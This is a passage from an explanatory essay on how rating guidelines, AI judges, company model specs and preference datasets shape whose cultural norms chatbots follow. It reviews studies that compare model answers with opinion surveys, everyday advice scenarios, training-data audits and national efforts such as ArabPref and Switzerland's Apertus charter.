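| **Weighted sum** | | **-0.55** | **-2.00** | **1.20** |

C wins easily, and A beats B by 1.45 points. Most of A's lead comes from the last proposition, because the grader counted an appeal to duty as pressure but encouragement to take the job as support. A grader trained mainly on text from a society where families decide such things together might do the reverse. If the probabilities of pressure were 0.80 for A and 0.10 for B, A would fall to -1.60 and B would rise to -0.95, so B would lead by 0.65 under the same rule.

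The ordinary reward model can still change the outcome. If it scores A 0.73 points higher, as it did after training on the mixed pool of raters, A finishes 0.08 points ahead even with the second grader.

The third proposition contains a cultural judgment, although it looks factual. A user who opens with "my father can no longer live alone" may think this already states the priority, since they would have no other reason to mention him first. Another user who opens with the same words may only be describing a practical obstacle.

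A writer could replace "puts pressure on the user" with two statements that are easier to check: "tells the user what a good son or daughter would do" and "tells the user to put their own life first". Giving both the same negative weight treats the two sides alike. The company should still compare the resulting scores with people's judgments of whole answers, because Balagopalan and colleagues found that verdicts were harsher when people reported which features were present than when they judged directly whether the rule was broken.

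### Rubrics and training on the text itself

A fixed set of propositions works for refusals, which are much alike, but advice varies too much with the question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate checklist for each prompt. A judge marks each item, and the weighted total is the reward. The checklist for the father's question could include an item about checking whether anyone lives nearby. A company that trains on huge numbers of prompts can't pay people to write every checklist, so language models write many of them and thereby determine which considerations count.

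Li and colleagues automated even more of the process. They had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules, using Anthropic's principles and a list of safety categories as references, and kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each pair of answers, their system selects five rules that are relevant to the prompt and on which the answers differ most, and an AI judge scores both answers on them. The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model had the highest safety score on a public leaderboard in January 2025, ahead of much larger models.

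The researchers also prove that picking the rules with the largest differences gives the most information about the "ground-truth" preference. The proof assumes that such a preference exists, which people dispute in the father's case. If none of the 100 rules mentions duty to parents, no selection method can add it.

OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) instead teaches a model the text of its safety rules. The model first answers prompts that include the relevant rules, reasoning about them in writing. A judge that also has the rules filters out bad examples. The researchers then remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the judge's scores serve as a reward. The same text guides both the judge and the model it rates,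 so a gap in the text affects both.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks for

The wording of a company's behavior document matters more when an AI judge applies it. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents with little independent guidance on how to write them.

The current Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can exercise judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec now rests on five values: staying faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports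 that care includes following relevant social and professional norms, and that OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style rules so that style can adapt to people's preferences.

On contested questions, the model should be objective unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective. It must not infer that request from what it thinks people want to hear. If a user in Manila has often mentioned going to Mass, the model may adopt a more formal tone but shouldn't slant its account of a law on contraception. This protects people who disagree with their neighbors. The model could answer the father's question differently depending on whether it treats a child's duty to a parent as a social norm or as a contested question, because a different default applies to each.

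The passages on human agency fit answer C best. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an instruction that the model should help users notice overlooked consequences, including that a harder choice may better serve their "deeper commitments". But the model should not treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have made. It could therefore ask whether going abroad fits what the user feels they owe the father. It still has to choose which consequences the user has overlooked, such as the father's loneliness or the user's stalled career, and a judge has to decide during training whether it chose well.

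OpenAI treats local manners differently from other local differences. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised that localization would never override anything above the level of a "guideline", the weakest kind of default, except to comply with the law. It also promised to disclose significant changes made because of local laws, especially if they could affect human rights. Both promises are among the document's "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged in the new version.

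The legal exception is large. The firmest rules, which no user or developer can override, include a ban on helping to violate "applicable laws". As with Surge's rule on illegal behavior, a judge that applied this ban literally could mark down dating advice for a gay man in some countries, while a judge that gave more weight to OpenAI's commitment to human rights would not.

Some defaults assume things about the user's family. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. When a teenager seems to be at risk, the model should encourage them to involve parents, guardians or other trusted adults. This is sensible for most teenagers but dangerous for one whose parents are the threat, so in that case the model needs to suggest another trusted adult instead.

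OpenAI's worked examples also reflect value judgments. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer provides the plan and mentions regulation, while the rejected one begins with ethical questions. The example favors users' freedom over lecturing, but a judge could generalize from it and penalize any answer that raises the father's needs before the user does. The same essay says the model should follow polite norms but not tell white lies that amount to flattery and work against the user's interest. A family in which everyone tells a frail father that he looks well might find the resulting answers cold.

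Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October revision is that many new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If that is right, the text helps a judge least on the hardest cultural questions.

OpenAI reveals only part of how it uses the Spec in training. It describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and writes it mainly for people, who can use it to tell whether a behavior is intended or a mistake. Different behaviors need different training methods, and the company is trying new methods to teach the five values. It also publishes test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Outsiders can use these to check whether a model follows the Spec, but they can't check which passages its AI judges are given.

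### What Anthropic's constitution asks for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is written mainly for the model itself, and several Claude models contributed to it. Anthropic calls it the final authority on how Claude should behave and aims to keep all its other guidance consistent with it. It covers the company's general-access models, but some specialized models don't fully fit it. When Anthropic released a new version in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the text to produce training data, including example answers and rankings of possible answers. Claude therefore also judges what its successors should say.

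The January version relies more on judgment than on rules. It tells Claude to act in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, and to be wary of flattening the differences between them. On divisive political questions, it compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant. Claude should give balanced information and by default keep its own opinion to itself, but it shouldn't pretend the evidence is balanced when it isn't. Unless there are signs to the contrary, it should treat the user as a fairly trusted adult member of the public.

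For harder decisions, the text lists considerations that include people's welfare and autonomy, the rule of law, and human relationships, communities and traditions. The list therefore covers both sides of the father's question, which makes it fairer than the specimen guideline, which omits family duty. But the text doesn't rank the considerations, so the model has to weigh them. A Nigerian critic of OpenAI's tobacco example can point to a sentence and ask for it to be changed. Objecting to how Claude balances autonomy against tradition is harder, because that balance comes from training as well as from the text.

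OpenAI argues that written rules should stay because intelligence alone can't determine which trade-offs to make between values. If "be helpful and safe" were the only rule, people would have nothing specific to debate. Anthropic could reply that no list of rules can cover every family, and OpenAI concedes that explicit rules won't capture everything that matters.

### How consistent AI judges are

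AI judges make rating guidelines easier to revise. OpenAI has published at least five revisions of its Model Spec since September 2025. After each one, a company relying on human ratings would have had to retrain its raters and perhaps pay for new ratings, while an AI judge can rate the old answers again under the new text. Training a model to follow the new text still takes time, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

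AI judges may apply a rule inconsistently because reasonable interpreters can read it differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows two remedies for this problem from law. One is to revise an ambiguous rule until interpreters agree more, as an agency or legislature might. The other is to leave the rule unchanged and tell interpreters how to read it, as courts do with their canons of interpretation. In tests on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations, both remedies made a panel of AI interpreters more consistent.

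For the autonomy rule, the first remedy might produce a definition, and the second an instruction such as "read the rule in light of its purpose". Either could settle the matter in favor of A without anyone noticing, because the method measures only agreement. The culturally specific rule in the earlier example, which described relatives' needs as pressure, would also score well.

Judges are much less consistent across languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models on five tasks in 25 languages. The average Fleiss' kappa between a model's verdicts in different languages was about 0.3, and consistency was especially poor in languages with little training data. Larger models and multilingual training did not reliably improve consistency. This is strong evidence against assuming that a judge tested in English will apply a rule the same way in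 Swahili. It doesn't prove that the judge adopts Kenyan norms in Swahili, because the judge may understand the text less well.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) addresses norms more directly. It tested reward models on material from ten cultures and found that they relied largely on surface features of an answer rather than on an understanding of the culture. An answer could therefore score well for mentioning a local festival even if its advice would embarrass a family from that culture. Neither study used a company's own guideline, so the size of the effect in commercial training is unknown.

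If an AI judge leans toward one kind of answer, its consistency makes the lean worse. Suppose 1,000 prompts resemble the father's question, and the judge gives A a 60 percent probability each time. If the company records only the favored answer, all 1,000 labels go to A, while human raters split 60 to 40 would choose B about 400 times. Recording the probabilities, as Anthropic did for constitutional AI, preserves B's 40 percent. But that figure measures the judge's uncertainty, which may have nothing to do with how many people would choose B. Only some of the human raters favored a US suicide hotline, but a judge with the same habit would favor it on every prompt.

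A company can test for such a lean by giving its judge the father's question in English, Tagalog and German, and then in English with the user's country stated. It has to decide beforehand what result it wants. The verdict should stay the same if the rule is a house standard, but identical verdicts are a warning sign if the rule is meant to follow local norms. A company that wants the judge to follow local norms also needs to compare its ratings with those of people in those places. Comparing them with a second language model's ratings isn't enough, because that model may have learned from much the same text.

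## Measuring whose norms a trained model follows

A trained model may follow norms that nobody intended, even when a company chooses its rules, raters and judges carefully. Researchers check for this in three ways.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model's answers with opinion surveys | Which population's answers the model's answers most resemble | What the model would advise in an ordinary conversation |
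| Ask for advice in everyday scenarios | Whether the advice fits a documented local norm | Whether most people there accept the norm |
| Audit the training data | Which subjects and values the data contains | How the trained model behaves |

### How a survey comparison works

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a test from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. They gave a language model each question with its lettered options and recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter. They compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

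Suppose a survey asks whether adult children have a duty to care for their parents, and researchers put the same question to two models.

| | Agree strongly | Agree | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in one country | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model 1 | 0% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Model 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The similarity score depends on how far the model's answers would have to move to match the people's. Moving every answer by one option counts as a distance of 1, so the largest possible distance with four options is 3. Model 1 is 1.2 from the country, so its score is 1 - 1.2/3, or 0.60. Model 2 is 0.8 away and scores 0.73, although it never disagrees and three people in ten do. A model can therefore score high even if its answers leave out the views of a large minority.

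### Findings from 2023 and 2024

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They concluded that human feedback had shifted OpenAI's models toward the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. These are some of the similarity scores for an OpenAI model without such training and a later one with it:

| Group | davinci (no human feedback) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
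|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The later model, text-davinci-003, gave answers less like those of all four groups, but the similarity dropped less for liberals and high earners. The general drop is probably partly because the model typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option, while people within each group disagree. AI21's model trained with human feedback still resembled the models trained without it, so this kind of training doesn't shift every model in the same direction.

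Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They used 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, which covers religion, family and politics in many countries. An Anthropic model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America.

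Even the countries whose answers were closest to the model's could differ greatly from it on a given question. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while about 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose it. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

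Naming a country had a larger effect but sometimes produced a stereotype. About 31 percent of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42 percent said it is acceptable. When the researchers asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model assigned a probability of 73.9 percent to "unacceptable" and 0.5 percent to "acceptable".

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) used only ten questions but covered 107 countries and territories in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, which they later extended to GPT-4o. The questions place a population on a map with two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. On this map, GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

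The researchers then told the model to answer as an average person from a given country. This reduced GPT-4o's distance from Jordan to 0.36 but raised its distance from Finland to 2.43. Across three of OpenAI's newer models at the time, naming the country reduced the distance for 71 to 81 percent of places. A company that adds the user's country to every prompt could therefore make its model worse for some users it already served well.

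None of these results shows what preference training changed, because the researchers had to compare different models or test only finished ones. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared open models at successive stages of training, using 245 questions that people in seven countries had answered. The table shows how many percentage points closer each model's answers were to American opinion than to opinion in the country named.

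| Country | Llama 2 before tuning | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | -2.5 | 3.5 |

Before tuning, Llama 2's answers were closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, but after tuning they were closer to American opinion. The other chat models showed similar trends. The gap between the United States and Germany or Australia did not change significantly. These results are the best early evidence that tuning itself moved models toward American opinion, though the shifts are only a few points.

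### Answers that change with the wording

People rarely ask a chatbot to pick option A, B, C or D. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested how much forcing a choice matters, using the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements with no neutral option. In 10 of 12 earlier papers that used it on language models, researchers pressed the models to choose an option. Without that pressure, four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested never gave a valid answer. In a sample of the invalid answers, 63 percent argued for both sides. Forcing a choice would have hidden these two-sided answers, just as a test that allowed only A or B for the father's question would hide a model's tendency to give the balanced answer, C.

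Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the researchers asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when they asked for its "view". When they asked for short essays instead of multiple-choice answers, the two models they tested switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on about a third of the statements.

Later models had similar problems. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on survey questions from 15 countries. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Khan and colleagues also repeated another team's test, in which models had to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the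 United States or in Nigeria. The main findings disappeared once the model could answer that it was indifferent.

Some survey results still have value despite this objection. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with different prompts and reordered options, and Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings for all but the oldest model. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models lean in the same political direction across different questionnaires. Averaging removes some of the noise from wording, but it doesn't show that a model gives the same opinion in free text. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend testing models in the situations where people use them, and limiting any conclusions to those situations.

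The choice of questionnaire can change which culture's values a model appears to match best. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reports that on a different values survey, GPT-4's answers matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. The "closest to Finland" result is therefore specific to the ten questions that produced it.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt. No language had a fixed lean, because the gap between two languages could shrink or reverse on another topic. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 40 countries. The models were good at placing each country's recent values but unreliable about how those values had changed. This study tested knowledge about countries, and a model could describe Jordanian values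 correctly when asked but still give everyone advice based on Finnish values by default.

### Advice in everyday scenarios

Scenario tests are closer to ordinary use. For *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built 9,261 scenarios for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference site. One is about what a host should do with a wrapped birthday present. According to the Atlas, people in Indonesia don't open gifts immediately, so the expected advice for that country is to set the present aside.

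The researchers tested three open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They asked each question both as a choice between two options and as an open-ended request for advice, and varied the information in the prompt.

| Information in the prompt | Correct choice between two options | Open advice that fits the norm |
|---|---|---|
| The situation only | 70–78% | 40–52% |
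| The country | 76–87% | 58–75% |
| The country and its norm | 93–98% | 93–96% |
| The country and a false norm | 29–44% | 16–43% |

A model that picks the right option from a list may still give the wrong advice when it has to write its own answer. When the prompt named no country, open-ended advice fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than the norms of the other countries. Naming the country cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points.

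Arif and colleagues also measured activity inside the models just before they began to answer. Naming the United States in a prompt changed this activity less than naming any other country did, so the models processed prompts that named no country much like prompts that named the United States. This supports the survey evidence without relying on multiple-choice answers, though the models were much smaller than today's leading ones.

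Prompts that stated false norms produced the worst results. If a prompt said that Indonesians open gifts at once, the models usually advised doing so. When the researchers blocked the false statement inside Meta's model, the share of fitting advice rose from 18 to 58 percent, about the same as when the prompt didn't include the statement. The model still contained its information about the country, but the prompt had overridden it.

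Following a false statement about norms is dangerous when it comes from an unreliable web page, but may be sensible when it comes from the user. Someone who writes "in my family, nobody expects children to look after their parents" is a better source on that family than the Cultural Atlas. The test's false norms described countries, not families, so a developer that trained its model to resist them should check that the model still accepts what users say about their own lives.

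The father's question sets a custom against a personal wish. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested models directly on such conflicts in *Whose Norms?*. In one scenario, a guest in Finland must decide whether to enter a host's sauna without a swimsuit or towel, as is customary. The model must choose between following the custom and allowing the personal preference.

Meta's Llama 3.1 allowed the preference most often, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. A model from the French company Mistral almost always followed the custom, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it. Models also allowed preferences more often in scenarios set in Western and Latin American countries than in those set in most of Asia and the Middle East. If that pattern held for the father's question, a user in Toronto would be more likely to get answer A and a user in Manila answer B, regardless of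 what they wanted. But many of the scenarios concern etiquette, where less is at stake.

The researchers also compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests. Llama and Alibaba's Qwen moved toward personal preferences, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved toward custom. Ryan and colleagues, by contrast, had found a shared drift toward American opinion. But the two studies measured different things, and a model can adopt American opinions about politics without adopting American views of table manners.

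### Countries are not cultures

Most of these tests treat a country as if it had one set of norms. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging a country's answers hides the disagreement within it. Davani and colleagues compared differences between individuals with differences between countries and found that disagreement within a country can be large. Borah and colleagues also put their scenarios to people in five countries, and participants agreed least when judging their own country. The models often matched the majority's choice but not how people were divided. The best correlation with the human distribution was 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match.

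Suppose 55 percent of people in a country think a child's duty to a parent comes first. A test that records this as the national norm would give full marks to a model that always chose B, the answer that puts duty first, and would mark down the balanced answer, C. A company that trained its model to improve this score would be teaching it to ignore the views of the other 45 percent.

The survey map that Tao and colleagues used has a related problem. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values with 225 items in English and Russian, warns that the survey index behind such maps doesn't work the same way in every cultural region, so two populations may get the same score for different reasons. *GYROval* also doesn't place models on a map of countries, because the two would be in different units. A model's position is a share of its answers, while a country's is a score calculated from standardized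 survey questions.

### Tests that lack their own guidelines

The people who write and label questions for cultural tests also need guidelines. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, reviewed existing cultural tests and found only one that presented any guidelines for its annotators. Under those guidelines, annotators only had to write a question seeking information about a specific country and provide supporting web pages. The other teams may have had unpublished instructions, but outsiders can't tell whether a "correct" answer in their tests is the majority's view, the annotator's own view or a cliché. The questions in one widely used test were translated from country to country, which produced a question about what Chinese people eat at Thanksgiving.

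Branco and colleagues wrote detailed guidelines and used them to create 327 questions about Portugal. The questions could not mention the country, since people don't normally name it when talking at home. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 36 percent correctly, and 78 percent when the researchers told it to assume Portuguese culture. On a test adapted from the older design, the same instruction made almost no difference, so that test had not revealed the gap between the model's knowledge of Portugal and its default assumptions.

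The first score is low partly because the guidelines called for questions that ChatGPT and similar models would ideally get wrong. Many questions also test facts, such as the year of the republican revolution. Whether a model knows that date is little evidence of the advice it would give a Portuguese user about an aging parent.

### Auditing the training data

An audit of preference data can reveal a gap before a company trains a model on it. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 items from Anthropic's public preference data into seven categories of values.

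| Value | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

They then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to three full datasets. Justice and rights had the smallest share in all three, with 0.04 percent in the data for WebGPT.

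These figures mostly describe what people asked about. A request for the nearest place to get a flu shot counts as information seeking, whichever answer the rater preferred. In the full Anthropic dataset, justice and rights made up 1.76 percent of both the chosen and the rejected answers, and the chosen and rejected shares for the other reported categories were nearly as close. The audit therefore can't show that raters rewarded information seeking over justice. It could put answers A and B to the father's question in the same category and miss that raters always chose A. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* gets closer to measuring what training rewards by counting which principle wins when two conflict.

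The audit is still useful for finding subjects that the data barely covers. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label cultural content in 5.6 million items from public datasets.

| Dataset | Use | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Examples of good answers | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 17.9% |
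| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 0.8% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations, for comparison | 23.9% |

Cultural content is much rarer in the datasets used after pretraining than in the pretraining data, largely because the later datasets contain so much mathematics, code and science. The researchers describe the decline as consistent, but the overall share is higher in the preference data than in the example answers. The preference data's share is also not far below that of real conversations, so this data may be more representative than the comparison with pretraining suggests.

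The labels are rough, because "cultural content" includes any mention of local food or holidays and the language model's labels often differed from those of human reviewers. For the later datasets, the researchers labeled only the prompts. A preference dataset with thousands of questions about family life could therefore count as rich in cultural content even if every preferred answer put the user's career first.

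### Which part of training is responsible

If a company finds that its model recommends the job abroad to nearly everyone, the cause could be the pretraining text, the rating guideline, the raters or the optimization, and each needs a different fix.

Pretraining seems to matter most for subjects that later training doesn't cover. Ryan and colleagues tested Starling, a reward model, on 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.93 with the preferences of Americans in a 2017 Gallup poll. But the language model trained with it did not acquire that ranking, and its preferences stayed close to those of other models built on the same pretrained model. So a reward model that favors autonomy may have little effect on a language model's family advice if none of the training prompts are about family.

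The evidence about raters is suggestive at best. The raters OpenAI described for InstructGPT were mostly young and college-educated, and Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models best matched the opinions of similar groups. They declined to conclude that the raters had caused the match, because OpenAI had not disclosed who rated outputs for its commercial models. Three of Ryan and colleagues' four main chat models learned from GPT-4's ratings instead of people's, and they moved toward American opinion too, which is another reason for caution. GPT-4 may have passed on its own raters' preferences, but these results don't show whether it did.

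Optimization can make a model almost always give the answer that a mere majority of raters prefer, as in the earlier example with groups X and Y. It may have less effect on whose majority the model follows. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF and found no strong effect on which countries' opinions their model matched, though they tested only one kind of model.

Companies also train models on examples of good answers before they use preference data, and many studies can't separate the effects of the two steps. Meta, for instance, never released the version of Llama 2 produced by the first step. Ryan and colleagues found that the examples had a much larger effect than the preference data on a word-guessing task. Training one model on the examples raised its accuracy by 36 points for American English but only 20 for Indian English. That is a difference in ability rather than norms,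 but guidelines for people who write example answers could matter as much as guidelines for people who compare answers.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the rating guidelines. Tao and colleagues suggest that human feedback made GPT-3.5 more secular and that rule-based rewards may have offset some of this in GPT-4, but they call this speculation. OpenAI changed too many things between the two models for outsiders to check.

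### An experiment that would isolate the guideline

To measure the guideline's effect, researchers would have to change the rules and keep everything else the same. They could proceed as follows:

1. Write 1,000 prompts about family, work and religion, and produce the same set of answers for each.
2. Recruit raters in two cities and assign them at random to one of three guidelines. Random assignment keeps the groups similar in everything except the rules.
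3. Train a copy of the same starting model on each group's ratings, with identical settings. Repeat the training several times, because results vary by chance.
4. Ask the trained models for open advice on new questions, and have people who don't know which model wrote an answer record whether it favors the user's plans.

With one rating per prompt in each group, this takes 6,000 ratings. The three guidelines could be the vague and culturally specific rules from the earlier example, plus the opposite rule about obligations to parents. The results might look like this:

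| Rule | Answers that favor the user's plans, city 1 raters | City 2 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Show more respect for the user | 70% | 30% |
| The user's own goals, free from pressure by relatives | 90% | 85% |
| Obligations to parents, free from selfish ambition | 20% | 10% |

In this invented result, replacing the specific rule with its opposite changes the figure by 70 points in city 1 and 75 in city 2. Changing the raters changes it by 40 points under the vague rule but only 5 under the rule about the user's own goals. The raters' influence therefore depends on how much discretion the guideline leaves them, so no fixed share of the result can be attributed to them. Researchers could estimate the other influences by repeating the experiment with a different pretrained model or a weaker penalty for moving away from it.

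Some published experiments contain parts of this design. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues varied the raters' instructions, but they measured agreement among the raters, not the norms of a trained chatbot. Balagopalan and colleagues came closer because they also trained models on the answers, but those models classified items as acceptable or not instead of giving advice. Mu and colleagues trained some chatbots with rule-based rewards and others with human ratings, but the two groups differed in both the rules and who applied them.

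Anthropic came closest to testing how a chatbot's guidelines affect its behavior when it compared a model trained on principles drafted by the public with one trained on the company's own principles. An AI judge applied both sets, so the comparison can't show how human raters would have responded to the change. A company that already employs thousands of raters could test this cheaply by giving two randomly chosen groups of them different wordings of one rule.

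## National versions and what governments require

In that experiment, raters in both cities would work from the same guidelines. A developer could also write different rules for different countries, and some research groups and companies have started to. Some governments have begun to tell developers what values their models should have.

### Asking raters about their own country

ArabPref is a set of preference data for the 22 countries of the Arab League. Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, built it because more than 400 million people speak Arabic but their customs differ. On alcohol, for example, the recorded norm is strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia, licensed venues only in Jordan and general acceptance in Lebanon. The data covers 200 topics, including "Elder Care Expectations".

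Each item pairs a preferred behavior with a discouraged one. The researchers collected norms from travel blogs, embassy advice and an existing database, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reword them. A team of 40 raters then checked the items meant for testing. Nearly all of them lived in their native country. Their instructions were short:

- Accept the pair if both behaviors fit the country and carry the right labels.
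- Reject it if a behavior is irrelevant, wrongly labeled or neutral.
- Answer from your own life in the country, and don't use GPT.
- Don't work on a country you don't come from.

In the worked example, a user asks about gifts for a visit to an Egyptian family. The preferred behavior is to bring something small, such as pastries or fruit, and the discouraged one is to arrive empty-handed or bring something extravagant. The correct verdict is "Accept".

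| Part of ArabPref | English | Arabic | Checked by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 15,530 | 15,530 | No |
| Test pairs | 3,300 | 2,964 | Yes |
| Multiple-choice questions | 992 | 992 | Yes |

The raters rejected about 15 percent of the English test pairs overall. They rejected none of the 329 pairs for Egypt, but 86 of the 137 for Djibouti and 112 of the 144 for Somalia. The researchers list travel sites and embassy pages for 13 countries, which don't include Djibouti or Somalia. If Somalia's 488 unchecked training pairs are equally poor, raters would reject about 380 of them, and a model trained on them would learn customs that Somalis don't recognize.

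Liang and colleagues trained three small open models on the data. With DPO, the Arabic-focused model Jais improved its GPT-4o scores for the cultural appropriateness of its Arabic advice from 3.40 to 4.24 out of 5. Its accuracy on the Arabic multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 39.4 to 40.2 percent. GPT-4o had a reference answer for comparison, so Jais may have gained partly by learning to write answers that resemble the references. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 answered 75.9 percent of the questions correctly without this training.

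The sources also limit what a model can learn from the data. Embassies and travel blogs tell visitors how to avoid giving offense, and many ArabPref questions are written as if a visitor were asking. A resident of Amman deciding whether to leave a father needs to know what Jordanian families argue about as well as what they would tell a guest.

### Writing the norm when the question arrives

A developer can also have a model work out the relevant norm for each question. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to write down the norms that apply to a situation. A second model, which they left unchanged, reads those norms and writes the answer. In one example, the answer to a request for sunscreen advice also covers suitable clothing.

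The training material came from 610 norms covering 124 countries and regions, or about five per place. For 340 of the norms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three scenes: one in which a person hasn't acted yet, one in which they follow the norm and one in which they break it. The first model had to state the same norm for all three scenes. This teaches it to separate what somebody did from what the community expects.

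On a test of 483 cultural questions, a small model mentioned at least one correct norm in 52.4 percent of its answers when working alone and in 76.8 percent with NormCraft. When people checked the answers to 50 of the questions, they found a correct norm in 73 percent with NormCraft, 75 percent with an untrained norm writer that had seen three examples, and 51 percent with the model alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from stating a norm at all, rather than from NormCraft's special training.

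The method suits a company with one base model and many markets, because staff can read a norm and correct it without retraining the model that answers. However, Arif and colleagues found that models usually follow a norm stated in the prompt even when it is false. For the father's question, the first model might write "In the Philippines, adult children are expected to care for their parents", and the second would then favor answer B. A company could reduce this risk by showing the user that sentence and asking whether it is true of their family.

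### Switzerland's charter

Apertus is an open model from ETH Zurich, EPFL and other Swiss universities. According to its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the team divided its training questions into ordinary and controversial ones. For the ordinary questions it used an existing reward model, assuming that people largely agree about what makes those answers good. For the controversial ones it wrote the Swiss AI Charter, which has 11 articles and draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism.

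An AI judge reads the whole charter and rates each answer from 1 to 9. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. For example, probabilities of 50 percent for 6, 30 percent for 7 and 20 percent for 8 produce a score of 6.7. The judge then compares the five best answers in pairs. The charter's clauses are numbered so that the judge can link its verdict to the text, but the judge has instructions not to think or explain when rating, so nobody can see which clause decided a score.

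The judge was Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team tested it by having the same model make good answers progressively worse and checking whether the scores fell. This shows that the judge gives lower scores to answers that are worse by its own standards, but not that those standards match how Swiss people understand neutrality or consensus.

The team did ask 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article of the charter, and about 88 percent of them passed an attention check. Excluding neutral replies, agreement averaged 97.3 percent. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since few people are likely to oppose "Respectful Communication" or "Preventing Harm". Disagreement is more likely over what to do when articles conflict, and respondents ranked the article on resolving such conflicts among the least important.

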